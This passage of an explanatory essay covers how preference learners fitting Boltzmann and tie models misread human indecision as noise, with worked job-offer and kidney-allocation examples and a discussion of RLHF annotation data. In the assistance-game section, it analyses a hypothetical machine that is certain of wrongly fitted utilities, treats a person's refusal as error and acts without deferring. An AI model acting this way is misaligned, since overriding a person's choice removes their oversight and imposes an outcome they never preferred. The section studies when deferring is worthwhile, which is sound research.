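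An experimenter could use this difference by randomly assigning people to different initial experiences. One group might start with the work in each job and the other with life in each place, and everyone would then experience both. If people are discovering a ranking they already had, the groups should end up making the same choices, even if they differed at first. If they are filling a gap, the early difference should last. Measuring confidence alone would not distinguish the two cases, since people become more confident in both. Arts and colleagues found that seeing a lottery's outcomes or making practice choices raised confidence and narrowed the range over which people randomized, even though they already knew the odds.

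Another test would change the description and the trade-off separately. Describing a lottery in a way that makes it harder to calculate, without changing its prizes or odds, should increase inconsistency in people who read their own ranking with error, but should not change which pairs people with incomplete preferences cannot rank. Adding a second feature that conflicts with the first, while keeping the options equally easy to understand, should create new unranked pairs. It could also make people's readings of their own rankings noisier, so an increase in inconsistency would not be conclusive unless it persisted after plenty of time and practice.

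## What a preference learner gets wrong when it reads indecision as noise

Preference learners can rarely run tests like these. They usually fit a Boltzmann model to a record of choices, which treats every inconsistency as an error around a single ranking. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this the predominant approach to learning from comparisons, including those that developers collect to align language models with human preferences. The fitted model assigns a ranking even to pairs that the person has no ranking of.

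### Three percentages that do not fit together

Suppose a learner sees the person with the job offers choose many times from each pair of jobs, with the same number of choices for each pair. When the person is undecided, they pick each job half the time. When they have a preference, they pick the worse job by mistake one time in 20. So they choose A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, and they choose B half the time whether the other job is A or A+.

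No set of utilities produces these three percentages. In the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, the utility difference between two options equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. A+ and A each split evenly with B, which means log-odds of zero, so all three options would need the same utility. But choosing A+ over A 95 per cent of the time requires the utility of A+ to be ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, higher than that of A.

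The learner has to compromise. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, selects the utilities under which the recorded choices were most probable. In this model, each option's predicted wins, added up over all its comparisons, must then match its actual wins. Let u(B) = 0, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the predicted chance of choosing an option that is better by z. B wins half the time against each of the other jobs, so

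σ(−u(A+)) + σ(−u(A)) = 0.5 + 0.5.

This holds only if A+ is as far above B as A is below it. If x is that distance, the wins of A+ give

σ(2x) + σ(x) = 0.95 + 0.5,

and the solution is x ≈ 0.66. The fitted model therefore predicts that the person will take A+ over A 79 per cent of the time, A+ over B 66 per cent of the time, and B over A 66 per cent of the time. It has invented a ranking of B against both of the other jobs and understated the only real preference. Even if the person never slipped and always took A+ over A, the model would predict that choice only 82 per cent of the time.

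More answers would not help, because this is not a sampling error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit settles on the Boltzmann model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The invented ranking therefore depends on which questions the learner asks. In the following table, the true rates at which A+ is chosen are 95 per cent over A and 50 per cent over B.

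| How often the learner compares A+ with A, relative to each other pair | Predicted A+ over A | Predicted A+ over B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
| One tenth as often | 57% | 54% |
| Equally often | 79% | 66% |
| Ten times as often | 92% | 78% |

Asking more questions about A+ and A, where the preference is clear, makes the model more accurate on that pair but less accurate on the others. If the learner never asks about that pair, the model fits its data perfectly but gives the two jobs equal chances of being chosen, even though A+ is plainly better.

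Some learners save time by choosing their own questions, which is called active learning. One method asks next about the comparison where the current model's prediction is closest to an even split. With this person it would keep returning to B, and so move towards the top of the table. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated a different method that picks the most informative question. It learned faster than random questioning when the simulated person's errors depended on the utility gap. When the person's preferences were redrawn at random each time, it kept this advantage only if the variation was small.

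Many learners also score options by their features, which lets them extrapolate. With equal numbers of answers per pair, fitting the work and friends scores replaces this person's range of weights on the work, 0.3 to 0.7, with a single weight of 0.53, and gives a β of 2.65 per point. The fitted model scores B a quarter of a point above A. If the distant employer then raised both of A's scores by two points, the model would predict that the person chooses the improved job over B 99 per cent of the time. But the person still could not rank the two jobs and would split their choices evenly.

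### A machine with less reason to ask

The misreading also makes the person look unreliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a fully rational person can appear error-prone just because they were forced to choose. The person in the proof has two utility functions and settles each forced choice by drawing a new weight w, much like the weight-drawer described earlier. The weights follow a bell-shaped distribution with average t and a small standard deviation τ.

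Let d₁ be the advantage of x over y according to the first utility function, and d₂ its advantage according to the second. The person chooses x when

w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ > 0.

The left side has an average of t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂ and a standard deviation of τ|d₁ − d₂|, so

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ|d₁ − d₂|] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with one utility function and normally distributed errors would follow a formula of the same shape. This is the probit model, which gives nearly the same predictions as the Boltzmann model. The only difference is that the apparent error here varies from pair to pair, and grows when the two utility functions pull in opposite directions.

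In the job example, the two functions are the scores for work and for closeness to friends. A+ is half a point better than A on both, so d₁ equals d₂, there is no apparent error, and the person always chooses A+. A is four points better than B on work and five points worse on friends. If the weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the apparent error is 0.9 points and the person chooses A over B 29 per cent of the time. To a learner that assumes one utility function, the person appears to notice small improvements every time but make large mistakes over trade-offs.

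The proof covers only unranked pairs for which the weights cluster around t, which Benavoli and colleagues describe as the weight the person intends to use. Someone with a settled weight of t who applied it imperfectly would make the same choices, so the result does not depend on the person lacking a ranking. Benavoli and colleagues point out that other ways of settling forced choices also make rational people look irrational. Unbiased picking does so in the fit above.

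Looking irrational has consequences in an assistance game, where a machine tries to maximize a person's utility but has to learn it from their choices. In the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the machine proposes a change to the status quo. It can make the change, drop it, or defer to the person, who then either allows the change or switches the machine off.

Suppose the person has job A, and the machine treats the fitted model above as certain. The model values the move to B at 0.25 points and predicts a 66 per cent chance that the person will agree to it. Deferring to the person is then worth only 0.66 × 0.25, or about 0.17 points, because the machine treats a refusal as a mistake. The machine therefore moves them to B without asking, although they do not prefer B. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best action for a machine that is certain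 of a person's utilities and treats the person as error-prone. In their model, the utilities the machine uses are also correct, so overriding a mistake benefits the person. In the job example, the utilities come from the fitted model, which wrongly ranks B above A.

A machine that allows for its own uncertainty has more reason to ask, since the person may know something it does not. If the person never errs, deferring is always at least as good as acting alone. If they do err, the answer depends on how the machine's uncertainty compares with their errors. Let m be the gain the machine expects from a change, q the standard deviation of its uncertainty about that gain, and n the standard deviation of the person's errors. The value of deferring, measured from the status quo, is

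m·Φ(m/r) + (q²/r)·φ(m/r), with r = √(q² + n²),

where φ is the normal density. With m = 0.25 and q = 1, deferring is worth 0.48 points if the person's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is better than the 0.25 points from acting alone. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, deferring is worth only 0.23, and the machine acts alone. The more of a person's indecision the machine attributes to error, the weaker its reason to defer.

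Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and giving the machine several utility functions to match. They show that if the person makes no errors, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the machine is uncertain. The machine may therefore defer, but it does not have to. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the change is better, so for an unranked pair, deferring leads to the status quo and acting leads to the change. The machine cannot use the person's ranking to choose between these outcomes. They have the machine take no action in such cases, but this is an additional rule, similar to Bewley's inertia.

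### Changing one's mind about a kidney

Researchers who want to build people's moral views into medical software have asked members of the public who should receive a scarce kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated such questions over up to ten sessions in two weeks. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second. In the second study, each question described two fictional patients by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and their weight. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, mixed in with other pairs and with the layout changed.

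Participants gave their own more common answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial ones. Wrong clicks do not explain the difference, because participants had to confirm each choice and took back fewer than 2 per cent of them. Unstable answers were associated with longer response times and, more clearly, with how difficult a participant found the pair.

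Most participants cannot have been choosing at random with equal odds. Someone who did would give their more common answer only about 59 per cent of the time over 20 showings, and the actual average was 86 per cent. That average could come from a group in which nearly a third chose at random and the rest had settled views, or from one in which everyone departed from their usual answer one time in seven. The standard deviation between people would be about 19 percentage points in the first group and about 8 in the second. The actual figure was about 14, so many participants probably leaned towards one patient without being firm about it.

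In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Answers were much less stable when the features were split evenly, with two or four favouring each patient, than in the easiest pairs, where seven favoured one patient and one favoured the other. This is what one would expect if people had no settled way of trading the features off.

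But the study also supports the noise explanation. Keswani and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann model to each person's answers to the other questions and used it to score the patients in the repeated pairs. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were closer. Indecision would also produce this pattern, as it would in the lottery experiments on strength of preference.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Someone who has an unchanging gap in their preferences and picks afresh each time should contradict themselves as much after two days as after ten. The growing disagreement therefore suggests that some people's views were changing. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were settling on a simpler rule, while the changes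 in others looked random.

The models' error rates were also 5 to 16 per cent higher for participants whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot than for those who were stable in both respects. However, participants had to choose one patient, so the results cannot distinguish someone who was torn between two patients from someone who was tired or careless.

### Answers with no preference behind them

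Developers of language models depend on forced judgements of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of these judgements do not reflect any preference. They draw on public opinion research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers close to random. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can sharply change a survey's results.

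Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two AI datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the content gave the person no plausible basis for a preference. One annotator, for example, rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

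They classed another 14 cases as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time. This resembles an unranked pair, since two considerations conflict and the person has no fixed way of weighing them. The greeting looks more like something the annotator did not care about.

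The 25 cases are 57 per cent of the 44, but all 44 were already inconsistent, so this figure is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. Ratings are also weaker evidence than comparisons. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer the greeting to an insult every time.

In the other collection, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful various requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts the pooled ratings in one direction. Part of the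 difference in ratings may arise simply because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### When noise is the right explanation

The Boltzmann model works well when a person's errors depend on a single utility difference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it then recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs people compared. In that case, a near-even split means two options are worth nearly the same, so a machine that picks the worse one does little harm. For the person whose weight is settled at 5/9, a learner would be right to treat jobs A and B as equal.

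This defence fails when the odds are inconsistent. Under the model, the odds of taking A+ over A must equal the odds of taking A+ over B multiplied by the odds of taking B over A. For the undecided person, the first is 19 and the product is 1. With about 20 answers to each pair, a standard statistical test would detect the misfit roughly four times in five. But few learners have such data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in more widely used RLHF collections, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

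A good fit also doesn't prove that people have a ranking. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Boltzmann model can represent any comparisons in which the preferred and rejected answers to a question come independently from two sources. A developer can create such comparisons without consulting anyone's preferences, by generating "good" answers with one program and "bad" answers with another.

A machine that reads an even split as near-equality may also underestimate how much the choice matters. At one end of the undecided person's range, B is ahead by 2.3 points, and at the other end A is ahead by 1.3. If the machine treated the jobs as nearly equal, it would choose between them on the basis of a trivial saving. It would also assign almost no value to giving the person time to settle on a weight.

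A more flexible noise model would fix some of this. If the apparent error depends on the trade-off, as in Benavoli and colleagues' formula, the model can predict that the person always takes A+ over A. With an average weight of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it predicts A+ over B 61 per cent of the time, which is closer to the truth than 66. But after a two-point raise to A, it still predicts that the person takes the distant job 97 per cent of the time, whereas a picker would choose each job half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related objection to richer noise models in RLHF. An answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and extra noise parameters do not distinguish the two.

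Pooling choices from many people is another way to deal with arbitrary picks. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators cannot rank two answers, 30 prefer the first and 10 prefer the second. If the undecided annotators split evenly, the first answer, which more people prefer, still wins by 60 votes to 40. The arbitrary votes lower its share from the 75% it has among annotators with a preference to 60%.

The result changes if the undecided annotators share a bias. If 70 per cent of them pick the second answer because it is longer, it wins by 52 votes to 48, although three times as many people prefer the first answer as prefer the second. Showing the answers in random order removes any bias towards whichever comes first, but not a bias towards length or wording.

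Pooling different people's choices can also make disagreement look like indecision. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited three. Choices split 53 to 47, yet participants gave their own more common answer 86 per cent of the time, so much of the even split came from people who favoured different patients. A model fitted to the pooled choices would treat the patients as nearly equal, just as it would if every participant had tossed a coin. But a hospital that always favoured the second patient would go against the usual judgement of about half the actual participants, whereas it would go against nobody's judgement if they had all tossed coins.

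Pooling choices from many people does not reduce the misfit among A+, A and B. A thousand people with the same gap in their preferences would produce the same three percentages, and the model would infer the same nonexistent ranking with more confidence.

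## Learning from people who may say they cannot decide

Unless a preference learner can record that a person has no ranking of the options, it will infer one anyway. The simplest way to record this is to let people answer "undecided" instead of choosing an option. The learner then needs a model of why people give that answer. Some models treat it as a sign that the options are nearly tied, and others as a sign of conflict between things the person cares about.

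### Undecided as a near-tie

Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 extended the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons that can end in a tie. Both versions start from a record of wins, losses and ties. They produce a utility for each option, plus one number for how readily the person calls a tie. Let d = u(A) − u(B), and let σ be the logistic function used earlier. In Rao and Kupper's version, the person picks an option only if its advantage, after some random error, exceeds a threshold t:

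P(A) = σ(d − t) and P(B) = σ(−d − t).

The remaining probability goes to "undecided". Davidson instead gives "undecided" a fixed weight, ν:

P(A) = e^(d/2) / [e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν],

P(undecided) = ν / [e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν].

Both versions reduce to the Bradley–Terry model when the extra number is zero. In both, people are most likely to be undecided when the options are equally good.

Many learners drop the undecided answers. In Davidson's model this wastes data but does not bias the estimates, because the odds of A against B among the remaining answers are still e^d. In Rao and Kupper's model, dropping them exaggerates the utility differences. If d and t are both 1, the person picks A 50 per cent of the time and B 12 per cent of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers estimates d as 1.43. Counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each option shrinks the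 differences instead. In Davidson's model with ν = 2, where people call a tie half the time when the options are equally good, it halves every utility difference.

A pilot study in *Indecision Modeling* shows both distortions. McElfresh and colleagues asked people 15 questions about which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so 30 per cent of the time. In the first group, 83 per cent of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the second, the figure was 89 per cent if the coin flips are dropped and 77 per cent if each counts as half a vote for each patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the people who asked for a coin would have picked the more popular patient if they had had to choose. Many of them were therefore leaning one way, though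 some may have wanted a coin because they thought it was fair.

Whether ties are worth keeping depends on what the learner wants to know. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Lee dropped the ties because they don't show which model people prefer. Ties were most common between models with similar win rates, and counting them reduced the estimated differences.

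Even without ties, 17.6 per cent of model pairs with at least 200 votes had win rates between 40 and 60 per cent. By Lee's formula, an experimenter needs about 730 votes for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 56 per cent. A near-even split in a smaller sample is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good. Because the votes come from many people, the split is also poor evidence of whether any one of them was undecided.

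Tie models fail for the person with the job offers because they measure all differences on a single scale. This person cannot rank the distant job against B over a band 3.6 points wide, so a fixed threshold would have to be at least 1.8 points. But the same person always notices the half-point improvement from A to A+, which requires a threshold of less than half a point.

Even when people can answer "undecided", a learner that fits Davidson's model can infer a ranking they do not have. Suppose the person says "undecided" 90 per cent of the time when asked about A and B or about A+ and B, and otherwise picks either job equally often. They are never undecided between A+ and A, and choose A+ 95 per cent of the time. If the model is fitted to equal numbers of answers for each pair, it predicts that they will be undecided between A+ and A 35 per cent of the time. It also predicts that they will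 choose A+ over B 27 per cent of the time and B over A+ only 1 per cent of the time, when the true figure for each is 5 per cent.

### Five reasons for not deciding

People may also decline to choose because both options are bad, both are good, or each is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues turned these reasons into competing models. Each model gives a score to choosing option i, choosing option j and staying undecided, and the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The learner estimates a threshold, λ, and a weight for each feature of the options.

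In the main study, each person answered 40 questions about patients who differed in age, number of dependants and weekly alcoholic drinks. McElfresh and colleagues fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Their analysis included 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once and 132 who had to choose. The last two columns of the table show the share of people each model fitted best.

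| When the person is undecided | Score for choosing i | Score for "undecided" | Coin allowed | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The options are close | u(i) − u(j) | λ | 27% | 20% |
| The options are far apart | u(i) − u(j) | Twice the gap in utility, minus λ | 10% | 23% |
| Both options are poor | u(i) | λ | 8% | 1% |
| Both options are good | u(i) | Twice the lower utility, minus λ | 21% | 1% |
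| Neither is better on every feature | i's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0% | 2% |
| Standard logit model | – | – | 5% | 3% |
| Neural network | – | – | 28% | 46% |

A model that guesses at random best fitted the remaining few people's answers. When people could ask for a coin flip, a near-tie was the most common of the five reasons for being undecided, but many people's answers better fitted the idea that they hesitate between two deserving patients. A learner that treats every "undecided" as a near-tie would misinterpret their answers.

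The differences in fit were small, however. For a typical person, the model based on two good options gave their actual answers an average probability of about 44 per cent. The model based on closeness gave about 43 per cent and the logit model 41 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, these differences are too small to establish why any particular person was undecided.

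In the forced-choice group, the models based on differences in utility also did better than the logit model. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that indecision affects people's answers even when they cannot report it, but there may be a simpler explanation in how the models score options. Both difference-based models give i a score of u(i) − u(j) and j a score of u(j) − u(i). Once "undecided" is removed, the log-odds of choosing i over j are therefore twice the utility difference, while in a standard logit model they equal the difference. Because the researchers limited every feature weight to between −1 and 1, the difference-based models could predict much more decisive choices. The two models that score an option by its utility alone did no better than logit, as one would expect if the advantage came from this doubling.

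The model closest to incomplete preferences was the best fit for almost nobody, but this result counts against only one extreme version of incomplete preferences. The model assumes that people judge an option only by the feature on which it compares worst, so even a large advantage on every other feature makes no difference. The person in the job example is much less demanding, because they accept only weights from 0.3 to 0.7. They would take the distant job over B if both its scores rose by 2.5 points, even though B would still be better for seeing friends.

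The study suggests that consistent answers can mislead a learner. When two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. A learner trained only on the forced answers would infer that one extra drink should decide who gets a kidney, even though most people did not want to act on that difference.

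### Several utilities at once

A learner can represent an unranked pair directly if it estimates several utility functions. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) let a person keep as many options from a menu as they like. Someone shopping for a laptop might keep a fast one and a light one, and reject a third that is slower and heavier than one of them. They don't have to say which of the two laptops they kept is better than the one they rejected.

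The learner's task is to find utility functions under which no kept option beats another on every function, and at least one kept option beats each rejected one. To allow for mistakes, the model compares options on each function with normally distributed error. For a pair x and y and two utility functions, with errors of size s,

P(keep only x) = Φ{[u₁(x) − u₁(y)]/s} × Φ{[u₂(x) − u₂(y)]/s},

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of keeping both is whatever remains after subtracting the chances of keeping only x and only y.

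This model fits the person with the job offers well. If the two functions are the total scores at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and s is a quarter of a point, the model predicts that the person will keep both offers practically every time when choosing between A and B or between A+ and B. When choosing between A+ and A, they will keep only A+ about 95 per cent of the time. Davidson's model could not produce these answers together.

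Benavoli and colleagues choose the number of utility functions by adding them one at a time until predictions of held-out choices stop improving. This gave the correct number, two, in all four simulated datasets. They estimate each function with a Gaussian process, a method of fitting curves that also measures the uncertainty of the fit. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the same likelihoods can be combined with other machine-learning methods.

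In a test on five standard datasets, Benavoli and colleagues predicted 88 to 93 per cent of choices correctly. Three rival methods that needed a single winner from each pair predicted 73 to 84 per cent correctly when a coin toss settled the conflicts and 80 to 93 per cent when a majority of criteria did. A computer, rather than people, generated the choices from measurements such as the roughness and strength of 3D-printed parts, using the same rule that the model assumes. The test therefore shows that the method can recover several utilities if they exist, but it does not show that people choose this way.

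The model also cannot properly represent indifference, because it assumes that no two different options are equally good. If two options had the same value on both functions, the model would predict that the person keeps both only half the time and picks each one alone a quarter of the time.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give indifference an answer of its own. They consider systems that learn how to behave from human comparisons, such as a self-driving car whose developers show people two recorded journeys. The person can prefer either journey, call them equal, or call them incomparable, perhaps because one was faster and the other safer. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first journey's advantages in speed and safety. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

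- The first journey is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- The second journey is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- They are equal: a
- They are incomparable: g|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + b

The numbers a, b and g describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. With only one objective and no "incomparable" answer, this is Davidson's model. If "equal" is also removed, it is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two objectives are again the job totals at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, then |δ₁ − δ₂| is 3.6 for A or A+ against B and zero for A+ against A. The score for "incomparable" therefore rises with the width of the band within which the person cannot rank the jobs.

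Learning from "cannot decide" answers is harder. A person who calls two journeys incomparable might think the first is faster but less safe, or slower but safer, and the answer fits both. Drago and colleagues proved that any model meeting some basic requirements has this problem when there are at least two objectives. A computer that adjusts its estimates step by step to improve the fit can therefore get stuck on a poor solution. Drago and colleagues found an efficient way to avoid this for two objectives but not for three.

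Even with unlimited answers, the learner cannot always identify a person's objectives. With two objectives, it can work out everything except which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well, so the learner could know that a person is torn but not between what. It can still recover each option's total across the objectives, but ranking options by that total alone would ignore the conflict.

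Using the spread of the advantages to measure conflict has another problem. If one option is slightly better on some objectives and much better on the rest, the spread is large even though the objectives don't conflict. Drago and colleagues can choose g so that a clear preference is always more likely than "incomparable" in such cases, but only with two or three objectives.

### Conflict between priorities

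Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, try to explain how being undecided arises. They assume that a person has several priorities, each with a complete ranking and a weight. When the person compares two options, they add up the evidence on each side separately. If dⱼ is x's advantage over y on priority j, and ωⱼ is that priority's weight, then

evidence for x = Σ ωⱼ max(dⱼ, 0),

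evidence for y = Σ ωⱼ max(−dⱼ, 0).

T is the sum of the two and N is the difference between them. If T is below some minimum, so little is at stake that the person does not care which option they get. Flanigan and Si call this indifference and give the example of a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If T reaches the minimum but |N| is less than a fraction c of T, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. Otherwise they have a preference.

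This "indifference" is broader than the usual kind, because a small improvement need not end it. But their idea of conflict matches incomplete preferences closely. If work and friends have equal weight in the job example, the evidence is 2 points for A and 2.5 for B, so T is 4.5 and N is −0.5. If c is 0.4, the person is in conflict as long as N is between −1.8 and 1.8. The person remains undecided until the distant employer raises both of A's scores by 2.3 points, or the employer near home raises both of B's by 1.3. The same limits apply to a person who accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. A+ and A cause no conflict at any value of c below 1, because all the evidence favours A+.

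With logistic errors, the probability of choosing x is σ(β[N − cT]). This is Rao and Kupper's formula, but with a threshold that grows with the total evidence T rather than a fixed one. The threshold can therefore be large for A and B, where a lot of evidence conflicts, and small for A+ and A.

Flanigan and Si prove that the standard models are a special case of theirs. If both thresholds are zero, the person always has a preference, and the log-odds of a choice depend only on the difference N, which can be written as the gap between two utilities, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The proof also requires the priorities to be separable, meaning that what a priority recommends in one case does not depend on what happens in others.

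Many ideas of fairness are not separable. Suppose there are two kidneys and two patients, one of them a relative of the person answering. The person mainly wants each patient to get one kidney, but slightly prefers their relative. When a learner asks about each kidney separately, the person can't judge what is fair without knowing who gets the other one, so the slight preference decides both answers. The learner then concludes that the relative should get both kidneys, a mistake that no number of forced comparisons would reveal. Flanigan and Si show that the more the person cares about equality, the closer the learned rule comes to the worst possible one by the person's own standards.

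People find such questions hard. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews with 20 people who each talked through three kidney decisions, and looked for signs of difficulty such as hedging, going back and forth or discomfort. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and eight people showed signs on at least two of the three decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Talking through a choice may encourage hedging, so these figures do not show how often people are undecided in an ordinary survey.

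To estimate how much harm forced answers do, Flanigan and Si simulated people who judged candidates for some benefit on five features. The learner fitted a standard logit model to their answers, but the simulated people used some other rule whenever they were undecided. The losses in the table are shares of the utility at stake, averaged over 40 sets of priorities.

| How undecided people answer | Average loss from the learned rule | Loss in the worst case |
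|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, which supports the view that treating indecision as noise does little harm in most cases, but the worst cases are much more serious. The estimated weights were also wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, which matters to anyone who uses them to describe what a person values. For people who followed their most important priority, for example, the estimates overstated how much they cared about it.

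Letting people say they are undecided also made learning faster in the simulations. With both thresholds at 0.4, the combined error in the five weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. A standard learner's error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people answered exactly as its model assumed. A learner that dropped undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no further difference.

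An undecided answer is informative because it puts both a lower and an upper bound on a weight. Suppose c is known to be 0.4, but the person's weight on work is unknown. If the person chooses B over A without error, that weight must be below about 0.35. If they say they are undecided, it must be between about 0.35 and 0.74. Lee could drop ties without losing much because the only question was which model people preferred. Dropping them loses much more when the goal is to learn how people make trade-offs.

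These gains may be smaller with real people. Flanigan and Si assumed that people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but they acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to avoid thinking. Their learner also chose its own questions, and undecided answers may be less useful when the questions are random. The standard learner did better in the most extreme simulations, where people were undecided about most pairs, but only because Flanigan and Si assumed that it received perfectly behaved forced answers even from these people.

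### What an even split can mean

Most learners get no "undecided" answers and can observe only that someone chose A about as often as B. To find out why, they could use the methods that experimenters have used on people. The following table shows what the four main explanations for an even split predict, assuming that the improvement and the fees are small. It leaves out people who pay to avoid blame or choose carelessly.

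| Probe | Error around a complete ranking | Indifference | Fluctuating tastes | Incomplete preferences | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Answers vary | Answers may vary | Answers vary | Answers may vary | No |
| Sweeten one option | It wins somewhat more often | It wins every time | It wins more often, or no change | It wins more often, or no change | Only indifference from the rest |
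| Charge for deferral | Pays if a rest would prevent mistakes | Refuses | Pays if tastes may change before the choice takes effect | Pays if they expect to make up their mind | Not among error, fluctuation and incompleteness |
| Offer a free lottery | Refuses, except by mistake | May accept | Refuses | May accept | Not between indifference and incompleteness |
| Charge for the lottery | Refuses, except by mistake | Refuses | Refuses | May pay | Partly, because a hedger with complete preferences may also pay |

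Charging for deferral is even less useful in practice than it looks here, because people in one experiment paid to avoid choosing between two equivalent gambles. Repeating the question is the easiest probe, and most learners already use it, but it does not distinguish between the explanations unless people contradict themselves more as time passes, which would point to changing tastes. Even that pattern is unreliable if people remember their last answer and try to be consistent.

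Sweetening is more useful if the learner compares the improved option, A+, with both originals, A and B. Suppose a person splits evenly between A and B. The learner then asks them to choose between A+ and B ten times, and they choose each five times. It also asks them to choose between A+ and A ten times, and they choose A+ every time. Someone who was indifferent between A and B and slipped one time in 20 would have only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of splitting evenly between A+ and B.

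Error around a ranking does not explain the answers well either. If A and B have the same utility, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person chooses A+ over A as often as over B. The single rate that best fits the answers is 75 per cent, but even at that rate the 20 answers are about 45 times less likely than they would be for someone who cannot rank A+ and B and slips one time in 20 when comparing A+ with A. The evidence would be much weaker without the comparison between A+ and A, because a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the person chooses A+ over B 62 per cent of the time, and five choices of A+ out of ten are only slightly less likely at that rate than at 50 per cent.

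But these 20 answers could come from incomplete preferences, from tastes that switch between the two ends of the range, or from a settled weight that the person judges with a lot of error. The learner can reasonably conclude that the person has no stable exchange rate it can use, without deciding which explanation is correct.

If the learner cannot ask any more questions, it should treat an even split as missing information rather than a utility difference of zero. Assuming a difference of zero would let it choose A+ over B as soon as the distant employer offers half a point more, a choice that missing information does not justify.

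### Acting on an unranked pair

A system can narrow the options without a complete ranking. If A, A+ and B are all on offer, it can discard A and show the person A+ and B. Choice-function learners produce such lists. The list is short when there are few conflicting criteria, but it grows quickly as criteria are added. If 100 options have random and unrelated scores on two features, an average of about five are undominated. With five features the average is about 44, which is too many to be much help to someone who wanted advice. The learner can shorten the list by finding out which weights the person considers unreasonable, even if it never finds a single correct weighting.

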